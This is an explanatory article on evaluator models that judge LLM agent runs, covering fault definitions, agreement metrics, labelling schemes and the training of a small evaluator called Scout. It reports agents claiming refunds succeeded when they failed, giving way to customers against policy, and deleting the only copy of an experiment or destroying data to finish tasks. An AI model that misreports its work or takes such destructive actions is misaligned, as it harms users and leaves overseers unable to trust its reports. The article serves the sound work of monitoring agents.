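# How trained evaluator models detect faults in LLM agents, and how far their judgements can be trusted

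## What agents, faults and evaluator models are

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. An *agent* is an LLM that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as an order database or a payment system, and the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the model finishes the task or the program stops it. Companies use agents for customer service, software repair and data analysis. Their runs can be long. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Tasks at a computer terminal took 33 steps on average, and the longest runs reached 200.

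People can't read all of this. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about two hours for a person to annotate one software-repair run. Developers therefore give the reading to a second model, called an *evaluator*. This is an LLM that reads a record of an agent's run and judges whether something went wrong, and it often identifies where and why. Many researchers call it a "judge", "verifier" or "critic". How far to trust its judgements depends a good deal on the kind of fault and on how much of the run it can read.

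### A refund desk

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests evaluators on a small simulated customer-service desk, where an agent handles refunds for an online shop. The agent has seven tools, which let it fetch the customer's details, look up an order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and reply. Under a written procedure, it must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or escalate if the order isn't eligible. Its reply must not claim anything that the tool results don't support.

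A *trajectory* is the full record of one run. Mohammadi writes it as τ = (g, s₀, …, s_{T−1}, a), where g is the customer's request, a is the final reply and each s is a *step*. A step consists of the agent's thought, its action (a tool call) and the observation that comes back. Pisupati and colleagues instead treat each call to a model or a tool as its own unit, so step counts from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

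A *fault* is something the agent did, said or omitted that is wrong by a stated standard, even if the task succeeded. Here the standard is the written procedure. Three invented runs show three ways to break it.

In the first run, a customer wants a refund for a kettle. The payment tool returns an error, but the agent tells her the refund has gone through. This fault is called overconfidence, which means that the agent claims more than its record supports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this form of it "false success" and gives the example of an airline agent that announced a $686 refund to a customer's card when the database had no record of it.

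In the second, the order is 45 days old and the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. The customer insists that the limit is 60 days. The agent has already read the policy, but it apologises for the confusion and pays the refund. This is sycophancy, which means giving way to what the user says or wants despite the evidence.

The third run is a routine full-price return. The agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy and then issues the refund without running the eligibility check. Skipping the check breaks a rule, even though the order happens to be eligible, the customer gets the right amount and the reply is accurate.

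### Why checking the outcome misses faults

The usual way to grade an agent is to check the result when it finishes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents with simulated customers, compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the required information.

A database comparison catches the kettle run, because the refund is missing, and the 45-day run, because a refund exists that shouldn't. It would have missed a milder version of the 45-day run in which the agent agreed that the limit was 60 days and then escalated the case anyway. The run with the skipped check passes, because its final database is identical to that of a careful run. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score on their test may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful run,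 since an agent might issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

Refunding an order without checking it is a fault even when the refund is correct, because the agent had no grounds for thinking it was correct, and the same omission on a different order can cost money. Mohammadi's simulation contains both cases. On a full-price return, skipping the check doesn't change the outcome. On an order with a restocking fee, an agent that skips the check refunds the whole order total when less was due. Mohammadi deliberately let the simulated payment tool refund unchecked orders, as real payment interfaces do.

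Agents seem to often reach the right outcome without following the required procedure, wherever researchers have measured this. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Of 840 runs, 69.29% reached the right outcome, but only 13.81% also followed the required process, so about four in five of the apparent successes broke some requirement. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined the successes of three models on τ-bench and judged between 27% and 78% of them "corrupt".

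These percentages come partly from evaluator models, which can be wrong, so their exact sizes deserve some suspicion. Yu and colleagues combined fixed rules with an LLM judge and failed a run for a single failed finding of any severity. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, although it was also one of the three agents, and their criteria covered rule-breaking as well as problems like leaving a customer's question unanswered. The gap exists whatever its exact size, and it also appears outside customer service. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the run as solved.

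### What an evaluator takes in and puts out

The narrowest input is the customer's request and the agent's final reply. In Mohammadi's simulation, the run with the skipped check ends in exactly the same reply as the careful run, so an evaluator that reads only the request and reply can't tell the two apart, however capable it is. Mohammadi then gave the same 14-billion-parameter model every step and told it to check each one. It flagged all 50 runs with a skipped check and none of 100 clean runs. The test covered one simulated desk with very clear-cut faults, so the perfect score shouldn't be expected elsewhere.

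Researchers differ on what to give an evaluator besides the record of the run. Cao and colleagues gave their judge the policy, the full transcript and the task's ground truth. Ground truth may help in a laboratory, but a shop doesn't have it for new refund requests. Pisupati and colleagues gave their evaluators only the step being judged and what the agent had when it took that step. An evaluator has to work under that limit to flag a fault while the run is still going. One of the reviewer prompts in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) sets a similar limit for a customer-service agent. The reviewer judges each step from the conversation so far, the shop's policy and the list of tools, without access to the database or the simulated customer's hidden instructions.

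What comes out can have several parts. For the skipped check, a full answer might look like this:

- a verdict: faulty;
- a location: the step that issued the refund;
- a critique: the agent paid without running the eligibility check, which the procedure requires before money moves;
- a score: 0.9, the evaluator's stated confidence that the run is faulty.

Few evaluators return all of these, and some add a label for the type of fault. The parts can also be right or wrong separately. Pisupati and colleagues had data scientists review the steps that their evaluators had flagged. The strongest evaluator had picked a genuinely wrong step about 88% of the time, but had also explained the error properly only about 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of its flags, then, pointed to the right place for a wrong or inadequate reason, which is awkward for a developer who means to repair the agent from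 the critique. (The reviewers saw only runs with at least one flag and rated only flagged steps, so these percentages leave out the faults that the evaluators missed.)

A score, unlike a verdict alone, lets people rank runs for review. If the shop's staff can review only twenty runs a day, they can take the twenty with the highest scores, and raise or lower the cut-off as the workload changes.

An *outcome-level judgement* is a single verdict on the whole run, usually on whether the agent completed the task. A *step-level judgement*, which many papers call process-level, gives a verdict on each step or identifies the first one that went wrong. An evaluator can read every step and still give only an outcome-level judgement. For example, the verifier in *SWE-Critix* (2026) reads a coding agent's whole trajectory and writes out its reasoning, but decides only whether the agent resolved the software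 issue.

Mohammadi tested how an evaluator's instructions affect the faults it reports. The 14-billion-parameter model was given every step of each run but instructed to report a fault only if the final reply gave a reason to. It still flagged every refund that the agent made without the check or for the wrong amount, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had fetched the order a second time instead of the policy. When it was instructed to check each step, it flagged all 50. An evaluator can therefore miss a fault even when its input contains the evidence, because its instructions direct it to look elsewhere.

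The two main kinds of evaluator are prompted and fine-tuned. A *prompted evaluator* is a general-purpose model with instructions to judge. It needs no training, and when the refund policy changes, someone edits the instructions. A *fine-tuned evaluator* is a model trained further on labelled judgements. Somebody has to produce the labels first, but the resulting model can be small and need little compute to run. Rahman and colleagues trained one with 4 billion parameters, Scout, and compared it with six much larger prompted models on finding the first mistake in a run. Scout did better than all six, the best of which found the mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. The same team wrote the labelling rules, trained Scout on labels made under them and ran the comparison, which probably gave Scout some advantage over models that had never been given those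 rules. Scout also found mistakes in scientific data analysis, which its training didn't include, so familiarity with the tasks can't fully explain its results.

### How model-based judging developed

Models that judge other models grew out of chatbot training. Developers paid people to compare a chatbot's answers, trained a *reward model* to predict those preferences, and then trained the chatbot to earn a high predicted rating. As *JudgeBench* (2024) notes, a reward model scores each answer separately, unlike judges that compare two answers side by side. In its basic form, it returns a number with no reasons. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied another method, asking a strong chatbot which of two answers is better and why. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with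 each other. The paper also recorded the first well-known biases. Judges tended to prefer whichever answer came first, and they could wrongly favour an answer padded with repetition. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths problems that it could solve when asked directly. Other groups soon trained models specifically for judging, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus among the early ones.

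All of these judged single answers or short conversations. Later work changed what the judge produced and what it examined. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to critique code, largely using programs in which contractors had planted subtle bugs. Raters preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones in 63% of cases, though it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, made the evaluator an agent and had it assess coding agents on 55 tasks with 365 separate requirements. It matched the consensus of three human experts about 90% of the time, against 70% for an ordinary LLM judge. *AJ-Bench* (2026) also found that agent judges did better than ordinary LLM judges, on 155 tasks in web search, data systems and graphical interfaces. The survey *When AIs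 Judge AIs* (2025) traces the idea of using agents as judges to dissatisfaction with judging agents by final outcomes alone, and much of the work since then judges the whole trajectory. Most of this newer work is in preprints from 2025 and 2026, and the people who built an evaluator are often the ones who tested it.

### Counting an evaluator's errors

Suppose people read 200 runs of the shop's refund agent and judge 60 of them faulty. Given the same runs, the evaluator flags 45 of the 60 faulty ones and 14 of the 140 clean ones.

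| | People say faulty | People say clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Evaluator passes | 15 | 126 | 141 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

*Recall* is the share of faulty runs that the evaluator flags: 45/60 = 0.75. A quarter of the faults get through.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean runs that it flags: 14/140 = 0.10.

*Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are faulty, here 45/59 ≈ 0.76. A person reviewing the flagged runs will therefore find that about one in four is fine.

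Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, because an evaluator that flags every run has a recall of 1. Mohammadi tested an 8-billion-parameter model that reached a recall of 0.99 by flagging 397 of 400 runs, including every clean one.

Raw agreement is the share of runs on which the people and the evaluator give the same label. Here it is (45 + 126)/200 = 0.855, or 85.5%. That sounds good until one notices that an evaluator that never flags anything would agree with the people on all 140 clean runs and score 70%. *Kappa* (in full, Cohen's kappa) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept its own overall flagging rate but handed out its flags at random:

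κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The people call 60 of 200 runs faulty, a share of 0.30. The evaluator flags 59 of 200, a share of 0.295. By chance both would say "faulty" on 0.30 × 0.295 = 0.0885 of the runs, and both would say "clean" on 0.70 × 0.705 = 0.4935. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.582. So

κ = (0.855 − 0.582) / (1 − 0.582) = 0.273 / 0.418 ≈ 0.65

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. An evaluator that never flags anything would score 0. Two human annotators in the study by Rahman and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the mistake. The refund evaluator's kappa of 0.65 and precision of 0.76 apply to a set in which 30% of runs are faulty. Both would change with that share, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

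The table is also accurate only if the people judged every case correctly. In the study by Zhuge and colleagues, pairs of human experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of their judgements before they discussed the cases. Some of the 14 false alarms at the refund desk could therefore be real faults that the people missed.

Papers differ on which outcome they count as positive, so this needs checking before their precision and recall figures are compared. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts a successful run as positive, so its recall is the share of successful runs that the judge recognises as successful. If the same 200 refund runs are scored this way, with "clean" as success, recall is 126/140 = 0.90 and precision is 126/141 ≈ 0.89. The evaluator looks considerably better than when faults are the positive case, but it still lets 15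 of the 60 faulty runs through.

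## Defining a fault and labelling agent runs

The refund desk has a written procedure, so its staff can say fairly easily what counts as a fault. An agent that repairs software or analyses data often has only a goal, so whoever labels its runs must first decide what counts as a fault. Rahman and colleagues defined faults for software engineering, work at a computer terminal and scientific data analysis, and released 1,423 of their labelled runs as a test set called TRAVERSE.

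Under their definition, a step is an error if it meets three conditions:

- It is a decision that changes the state of the task. A thought or action that the agent commits to can qualify, but a passive look at a file can't.
- It is wrong on the evidence that the agent had at that point, without hindsight.
- It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Only the agent's thought and action can be wrong, because the observation is the environment's response. The *first mistake* is the earliest step that meets all three conditions.

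Because the definition bans hindsight, an agent isn't blamed for bad luck. If the shop's database lists the wrong delivery date and the agent refunds a 45-day-old order that appears to be 20 days old, the shop loses money but the agent has committed no fault. The requirement that a fault be a state-changing decision affects which step is blamed. An agent that opens the wrong file commits a fault only when it edits the code because of what it read there.

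Rahman and colleagues explicitly allow a run to contain an error and still succeed, and they count 343 such runs. Taken literally, though, their third condition rules out mistakes that the agent later repairs, since no later step can rescue a run that has left every path to a solution. In practice the condition must mean something looser, like "heads in the wrong direction". The evaluator models that they tested on TRAVERSE were given a differently worded prompt, in which an error also "directly contributes to a wrong outcome or prevents the task from being solved correctly". A repaired mistake arguably does neither. The difference in wording may therefore explain some of the disagreement between models and annotators about which runs contain a mistake.

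The definition doesn't count harmful acts as faults if they advance the task. The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment freed disk space it needed, so the deletion didn't lead away from a solution. In a safety audit of the runs, an evaluator model flagged 65 unsafe actions, and 54% of them were on steps that the gold labels marked correct. Skipping an eligibility check would likewise not count as a fault if the order happened to be eligible. TRAVERSE's labels cover errors in doing the task, so a team that also cares about harm or procedure needs a separate standard and labels for those.

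### Other ways to place the blame

Some groups define the fault by its effect on the outcome. In *CORRECT* (2025), a step of a failed run is a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct step would have turned the failure into a success. The target is the earliest one:

k* = min { k : R(τ) = 0 and R(τ with step k corrected) = 1 }

Here R is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. *ReCast* (2026) describes the rerun this implies, which keeps everything before the step fixed, substitutes a feasible corrective action and lets the system continue. This gives "caused the failure" a testable meaning. However, agents vary between attempts, so a single rerun can succeed by luck. A successful run also has no decisive error by definition, even if the agent behaved carelessly.

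*LongRCA Bench* (2026) also requires that the error remain unrepaired at the end of the run. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 4, repairs it at step 9 and makes a fatal one at step 15. The TRAVERSE label is step 4 and the *LongRCA Bench* label is step 15. An evaluator that had perfectly learned one convention would mislabel this run under the other.

If an agent follows a flawed strategy for many steps, the instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) assign the fault to the step that introduced it. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excludes runs that failed because of the infrastructure, but counts an agent's failure to handle a tool's error message. By contrast, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a set of annotated agent runs, includes rate limits and server errors among its error types. This makes sense for a developer who wants to know everything that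 broke, but it would be an unfair measure of the agent.

### How people labelled the TRAVERSE runs

The kappas of 0.77 and 0.73 quoted earlier measure agreement between two annotators who independently looked for the first mistake in every run. A third annotator resolved most disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained in dispute.

These figures may be somewhat inflated. For the science runs, at least, the annotation screen showed the correct answer and suggestions from evaluator models. Annotators had instructions to check every step themselves, but two people who see the same suggestions are likely to agree more often, and knowing the right answer makes it harder to judge a step without hindsight. Discarding unresolved runs also removes some of the hardest cases.

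The team took step labels for software engineering and terminal work from two existing collections, TRAIL and the one in *CodeTracer* (2026), then verified and standardised them. In each science run, annotators marked only the first mistake.

Other studies also find that people usually agree on the location of a fault, but not always. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators working separately all chose the same point of failure in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did in 95.90%. The labels in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) are unanimous, but the annotators discussed uncertain cases until they agreed, so the unanimity doesn't show how difficult the cases were.

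### What the labelled runs showed

Rahman and colleagues compared the labels with the final outcomes of all 2,518 runs. They report how many solved runs contained a mistake, how many failed runs did not, and how many runs contained a mistake overall. The numbers of failed runs with a mistake and solved runs without one can be worked out by subtraction.

| | Contains a first mistake | No step labelled wrong | Total |
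|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | 808 | 1,151 |
| Task failed | 779 | 588 | 1,367 |
| Total | 1,122 | 1,396 | 2,518 |

(The paper's counts don't fully agree with each other. Its introduction gives 2,620 runs, and the test set contains 600 software-engineering runs although the corpus lists 565.)

Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering but only 19% in terminal work. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback, since a failing test exposes a bad edit and a passing test confirms the repair. Another possible explanation is that annotators flagged milder mistakes in the software runs. Surprisingly, within each of these two domains, agents that acknowledged their mistake solved the task about as often as agents that didn't.

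The 588 failed runs without a labelled mistake make up 43% of all failures. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up over several weak decisions. An evaluator trained on these step labels would learn to label such runs as free of mistakes, even though they failed.

They also report that about 84% of failed runs in software engineering and terminal work end "silently", on a step labelled correct. Part of this follows from the method, because a failed run with no step labelled wrong must end on one labelled correct. Still, the last step is a poor place to look for the fault.

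Wrong steps come in clusters. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The paper cites this as evidence that errors spread from step to step. Some of the clustering probably also comes from difficult tasks, on which an agent makes many unrelated mistakes.

The safety audit covered solved runs as well as failed ones. A keyword scan picked out suspicious actions, and an evaluator model judged each one in the context of the whole run. All 65 actions that it flagged were unnecessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Most overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. Among more than a thousand solved runs, one evaluator model flagged 3 with an irreversible, destructive action, and another flagged 14.

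### How fine the categories should be

A verdict alone gives a developer little to work with, so most labelling schemes also sort faults into types. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduces MAST, a scheme for systems in which several agents work together. It has 14 failure types in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. The types include repeating a step and losing the conversation history. The team built MAST from 150 runs and refined the definitions over three rounds, until the human annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.88. An automatic annotator that used OpenAI's o1 model reached 0.77.

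Rahman and colleagues used a much finer scheme, with 88 categories in 10 families. After people had located the mistakes, two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, sorted them independently. The models agreed at a kappa of 0.66 on the family but only 0.30 on the exact category. Chance agreement is low with so many categories, so the models probably chose the same one for only about a third of the mistakes.

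The codebook's labels can overlap. Suppose an agent runs a command that depends on a library that isn't installed. This could be labelled a "false assumption", which belongs to the reasoning family, or a "wrong environment assumption" or "unchecked state", which belong to the family for tools and environment. All three labels are accurate, but the model has to pick one.

The same overlap can make a fault disappear from the statistics. The codebook defines "overconfidence" as unwarranted certainty where doubt was clearly due, and its count is zero. Agents in these runs did declare unfinished work complete and misjudge whether a test had passed, but the codebook has separate categories for those faults, so the zero doesn't mean that the agents were never overconfident.

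MAST's higher kappa measures agreement between people who had worked on the definitions together, whereas the TRAVERSE figures compare two models that received a finished codebook. The higher figure therefore doesn't prove that 14 categories are the right number. *Repair or Resample?* reduced MAST to four categories, and its three annotators still reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of only 0.62 on the main category. Working through the definitions together may improve agreement at least as much as using fewer categories.

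A labelling scheme also has to suit the agent system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three of MAST's fault types depend on the agents sharing one process, so they don't arise when each agent keeps its own private context.

All this favours training on coarse labels. If two capable models can't agree on the category, an evaluator trained on one model's choices will mostly learn that model's labelling tendencies, and nobody can say whether a mismatch with the test labels is an error. Many fine categories also have too few examples to learn from. For example, the memory family has 86 mistakes across 10 categories. Rahman and colleagues draw conclusions only from the broader labels, such as the mistake's family and whether it was a new error or a consequence of an earlier one (kappa 0.64).

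This last distinction helps when choosing training examples. Action faults, such as invalid commands, are 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while faults of reasoning and planning are 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. If an evaluator were trained equally on every labelled mistake, many of its examples would be symptoms of earlier ones. The finer detail can go into the written critique. A shop could also define a few categories that refer to visible events, such as "issued a refund without an eligibility check", which would cause much less disagreement.

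### What the evaluator may see

An evaluator that reads only the final reply takes little compute, and it can catch a reply that contradicts itself or fails to answer the customer. To assess the agent's steps, it needs a record of either the steps so far or the whole run.

An evaluator that sees only the steps so far can act during the run, for example by stopping a refund before the money is sent. But it can't see what happens next, so it will sometimes object to an odd-looking step that the agent was about to justify. Diagnosis is easier with the completed run, because a test that fails at step 30 can reveal a bad edit at step 12. *LongRCA Bench* is explicitly intended for this retrospective use. An evaluator trained on completed runs may come to depend on evidence from later steps, which won't be available if it is used to monitor runs in progress.

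The standard for judging a step can be chosen separately from what the evaluator reads. In the TRAVERSE tests, models read the whole run but had to judge each step on what the agent knew at the time. This is reasonable for diagnosis, but the model must ignore an outcome it has just read.

Annotators may see more of a run than the evaluator does. Pisupati and colleagues showed their evaluators only the steps so far, while the annotators who rated the critiques could read the whole run. An annotator might reject a warning because the agent turned out to be right two steps later, even though the warning was sensible at the time. If those ratings became training data, training would penalise the evaluator for not knowing what happened later in the run.

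A run may also lack the agent's thoughts. The agent framework OpenHands doesn't expose them, so Rahman and colleagues removed the thought field from those runs and judged the actions alone. An evaluator that has learned to find mistakes by reading an agent's reasoning may do worse when that reasoning is missing.

### Which feedback to collect

Six kinds of feedback are in common use or easy to obtain. They differ in what they cost to collect and in what an evaluator can learn from them.

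| Feedback | Main cost | What it teaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels | Almost nothing if a program can check the result | Whether a run succeeded | The location of the fault, and faults that don't change the result |
| Step labels | Expert reading time | Where a run went wrong | Gradual failures, and harm outside the definition |
| Preferences between runs | Reading two runs for each judgement | Which attempt is better | Whether either attempt is acceptable |
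| Human corrections of critiques | Reading the run and the evaluator's critiques | Whether an explanation is sound | Faults that the evaluator never flagged |
| Planted faults | Building clean runs and a way to alter them | The exact type and place of a known fault | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Labels from a stronger model | Computing time, plus human checks | That model's standard, at large scale | Faults that the stronger model misses |

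Outcome labels are a poor substitute for labels on the agent's conduct. Of the 2,518 runs, 343 were solved with a mistake and 588 failed without one, so the outcome is misleading about whether the agent made a mistake in 931 runs (37%). *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tries to get step-level information from outcome labels. Its method builds a reference from runs known only to have failed and uses it to score each step of a new failure, so nobody has to label individual steps.

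Step labels are expensive. Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators $12.66 per run for 30 to 40 minutes of work. At that rate, two independent readings of 2,518 runs would cost about $64,000, not including the cost of settling disagreements. The cost could be higher, since Pisupati and colleagues cite the same work for their figure of two hours per software-repair run. Step labels are the only direct human evidence of where natural mistakes occur. It makes sense to label a varied sample of runs, and to define a fault first, because changing the definition afterwards means reading the runs again.

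Preference labels worked well for chatbots because a person can compare two short answers in about a minute. Comparing two 30-step agent runs takes far longer, and the label still records only which run was better. The better run may still be faulty, for example if both agents skipped a required eligibility check. Preference labels are most useful when the evaluator has to choose between several attempts at the same task.

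Correcting critiques is faster than annotating from scratch, because the reviewer starts from specific claims. Pisupati and colleagues report that it takes about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-science run. Their reviewers rated critiques as sound, as correctly placed but poorly reasoned, or as ones that shouldn't have been made, and could add a comment. Unlike bare verdicts, such ratings can be used to train an evaluator to give better reasons, but not to find more faults, because reviewers never opened the runs in which no evaluator had flagged anything. A team could fix this by also giving reviewers a random sample of unflagged runs.

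The label on a planted fault is certain, because whoever planted the fault knows where it is. Planting also helps to supply examples of faults that are rare but serious. Deshpande and colleagues had very few examples in many of their categories, and they suggest altering existing runs to create more. The altered runs must be believable, though. If someone deletes the eligibility check from a finished run but leaves a later thought that mentions its result, an evaluator can learn to spot the inconsistency instead of the missing check, so the steps after the fault usually need to be rewritten or rerun.

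A stronger model can label thousands of runs overnight, but strong models did badly at locating mistakes on TRAVERSE. A team could sensibly have people locate the mistakes and models sort them, as Rahman and colleagues did. It could also have several strong models vote on the location and send only the disputed runs to people. However, agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately, because models trained on similar data can make the same errors. People could therefore usefully check some of the unanimous cases too.

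## Training an evaluator on labelled runs

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter evaluator, starting from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an openly available reasoning model. Scout works through a run in writing before it labels the steps, so its training data had to include explanations as well as labels. The annotators hadn't explained their labels, so the team had a larger model write the explanations. They then trained Scout in two stages. During supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate those explanations. During reinforcement learning, it wrote its own and was rewarded for correct labels.

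### Writing explanations for known labels

The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, received each run with the gold labels and wrote an analysis that judged every step and ended in a list of verdicts. A program compared the verdicts with the labels. If any differed, Gemini wrote the analysis again until all of them matched.

Gemini would have been a poor teacher without the labels. When it had to find the first mistake unaided, it succeeded in only 12.1% of the faulty software-engineering runs and 32.2% of the faulty terminal runs. With the labels, it only had to explain a known mistake, which is much easier. Because the judgements come from people and only the wording comes from Gemini, Scout can in principle become better than its teacher.

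The filter checks the verdicts but not the reasons, and a capable model can write a plausible reason for a wrong label. The released set has 2,416 analyses, the same as the number of software and terminal runs in the corpus, so Gemini seems to have eventually justified the labels of every run. Any labels the annotators got wrong therefore went into the training data with plausible explanations.

Of these 2,416 runs, 1,088 contain a wrong step, but only about 9% of all steps are wrong. Scout trained on 1,904 of the runs.

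### Imitating the analyses

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of the accepted analysis become more probable. The loss for one example is

L = − Σ_t log π(c_t | x, c_<t)

Here x is the run and the judging instructions, c_t is the t-th token of the analysis, c_<t is everything in the analysis before it, and π is the probability that Scout assigns. A token that Scout gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3. The sum leaves out the tokens of the run, so Scout learns to write the analysis rather than to imitate the agent. The team trained all of the model's weights for three passes over the data, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

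This loss weights every token equally. An analysis can run to thousands of tokens, of which the verdicts at the end are probably a few dozen, so a model can greatly reduce the loss by copying the style of the analyses while still getting verdicts wrong. Also, during this stage Scout only continues text that Gemini wrote, whereas in use it has to continue its own text, including any early misreading of the run.

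### Learning from its own analyses

In the second stage, Scout writes whole analyses itself, and a program scores them on their verdicts alone. The method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each run Scout writes four analyses, and each receives a reward r. GRPO converts the rewards into *advantages* by comparing each with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the four) / (standard deviation of the four)

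Suppose the rewards are 0.62, 0.62, 0.30 and 0. Their mean is 0.385 and their standard deviation is about 0.26, so the advantages are about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Training then makes the tokens of the first two analyses more probable and those of the other two less probable. The quantity it maximises is, averaged over the tokens of each analysis and then over the four analyses,

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − β · KL

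The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the analysis. If the advantage is positive, raising ρ raises the objective, but only up to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the objective stops rising once the token is 20% more probable, which keeps a lucky analysis from changing the model too much in one round. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference copy, and β sets the weight of that term. Rahman and colleagues set β to only 0.001, so the term constrained Scout only weakly. Each update used 128 analyses from 32 runs, and training made eight passes over the data.

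If all four analyses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the evaluator learns nothing from that run. Much of the reward's design follows from this.

### The reward

The reward for one analysis is

r = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole run is right, otherwise 0)

On a run that contains wrong steps, the step score is R_c × R_i. R_c is the share of the correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i is the share of the wrong steps that it labels wrong. On a clean run R_i doesn't exist, so the step score is 1 if Scout labels every step correct and 0 otherwise. (The paper calls the two kinds of run "failed" and "correct", but the formula only works if "failed" means that the run has a wrong step, whether or not the agent solved the task.)

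Two simpler rewards would have been worse. One would pay only when every label matches, and on a long run Scout would almost never earn it. The other would average the two recalls. The trouble with that shows up on a run of 40 steps, 4 of them wrong:

| Scout's labels | R_c | R_i | Average of the recalls | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Every step wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
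| 2 of 4 caught, 3 of 36 wrongly flagged | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 of 4 caught, 1 of 36 wrongly flagged | 0.97 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Calling every step correct takes no skill, but it would score 0.5 if R_c and R_i were averaged. Multiplying them reduces that score to 0. In the third row, R_c is 33/36 and R_i is 2/4, so the step score is 0.458 and the reward is 0.7 × 0.458 + 0.3 ≈ 0.62.

Flagging every step still earns 0.3 on this run because the run is faulty, but it would earn 0 on a clean run. The 0.3 is meant to help early in training, when Scout may write four analyses of a faulty run without catching a real mistake in any of them. The product is then zero for all four. With the extra term, an analysis that recognises the run as faulty scores higher than one that calls it clean, so Scout can learn from the difference.

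The reward has side effects that Rahman and colleagues don't discuss. Once Scout has decided that a run is faulty, false flags on individual steps lower the reward only slightly. In the third row, one more false flag would lower it by about 0.01, while correctly flagging one more faulty step would raise it by 0.16. The reward also doesn't depend on the order of the steps. In the last row, if the single false flag falls before the first real mistake, Scout has named the wrong step as the first mistake and still earns 0.98. The reward therefore trains Scout only indirectly to find the first mistake, which is the ability the paper emphasises most.

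On a clean run, by contrast, a single false flag loses the entire reward. Suppose Scout typically earns 0.62 on a faulty run that it recognises. Flagging a doubtful run then raises the expected reward only if the chance that the run is faulty exceeds 1/(1 + 0.62), or about 62%. This threshold suits a team that wants few false alarms. A team that worries more about missed faults could give partial credit for clean runs that are falsely flagged, or give more weight to the verdict on faulty runs.

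### How frontier models do on TRAVERSE

The table gives the full results for the six prompted evaluators that Rahman and colleagues tested on TRAVERSE. It shows how often each model named the exact first mistake in the runs that had one, and its F1 for deciding whether a run had a mistake. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The last row, which isn't in the paper, shows the F1 an evaluator would get by flagging every run, calculated from the number of faulty runs in each set.

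| Evaluator | First mistake: software | First mistake: terminal | First mistake: science | F1: software | F1: terminal | F1: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% | 65.1% | 88.1% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% | 63.7% | 87.8% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% | 42.8% | 88.2% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 80.0% |
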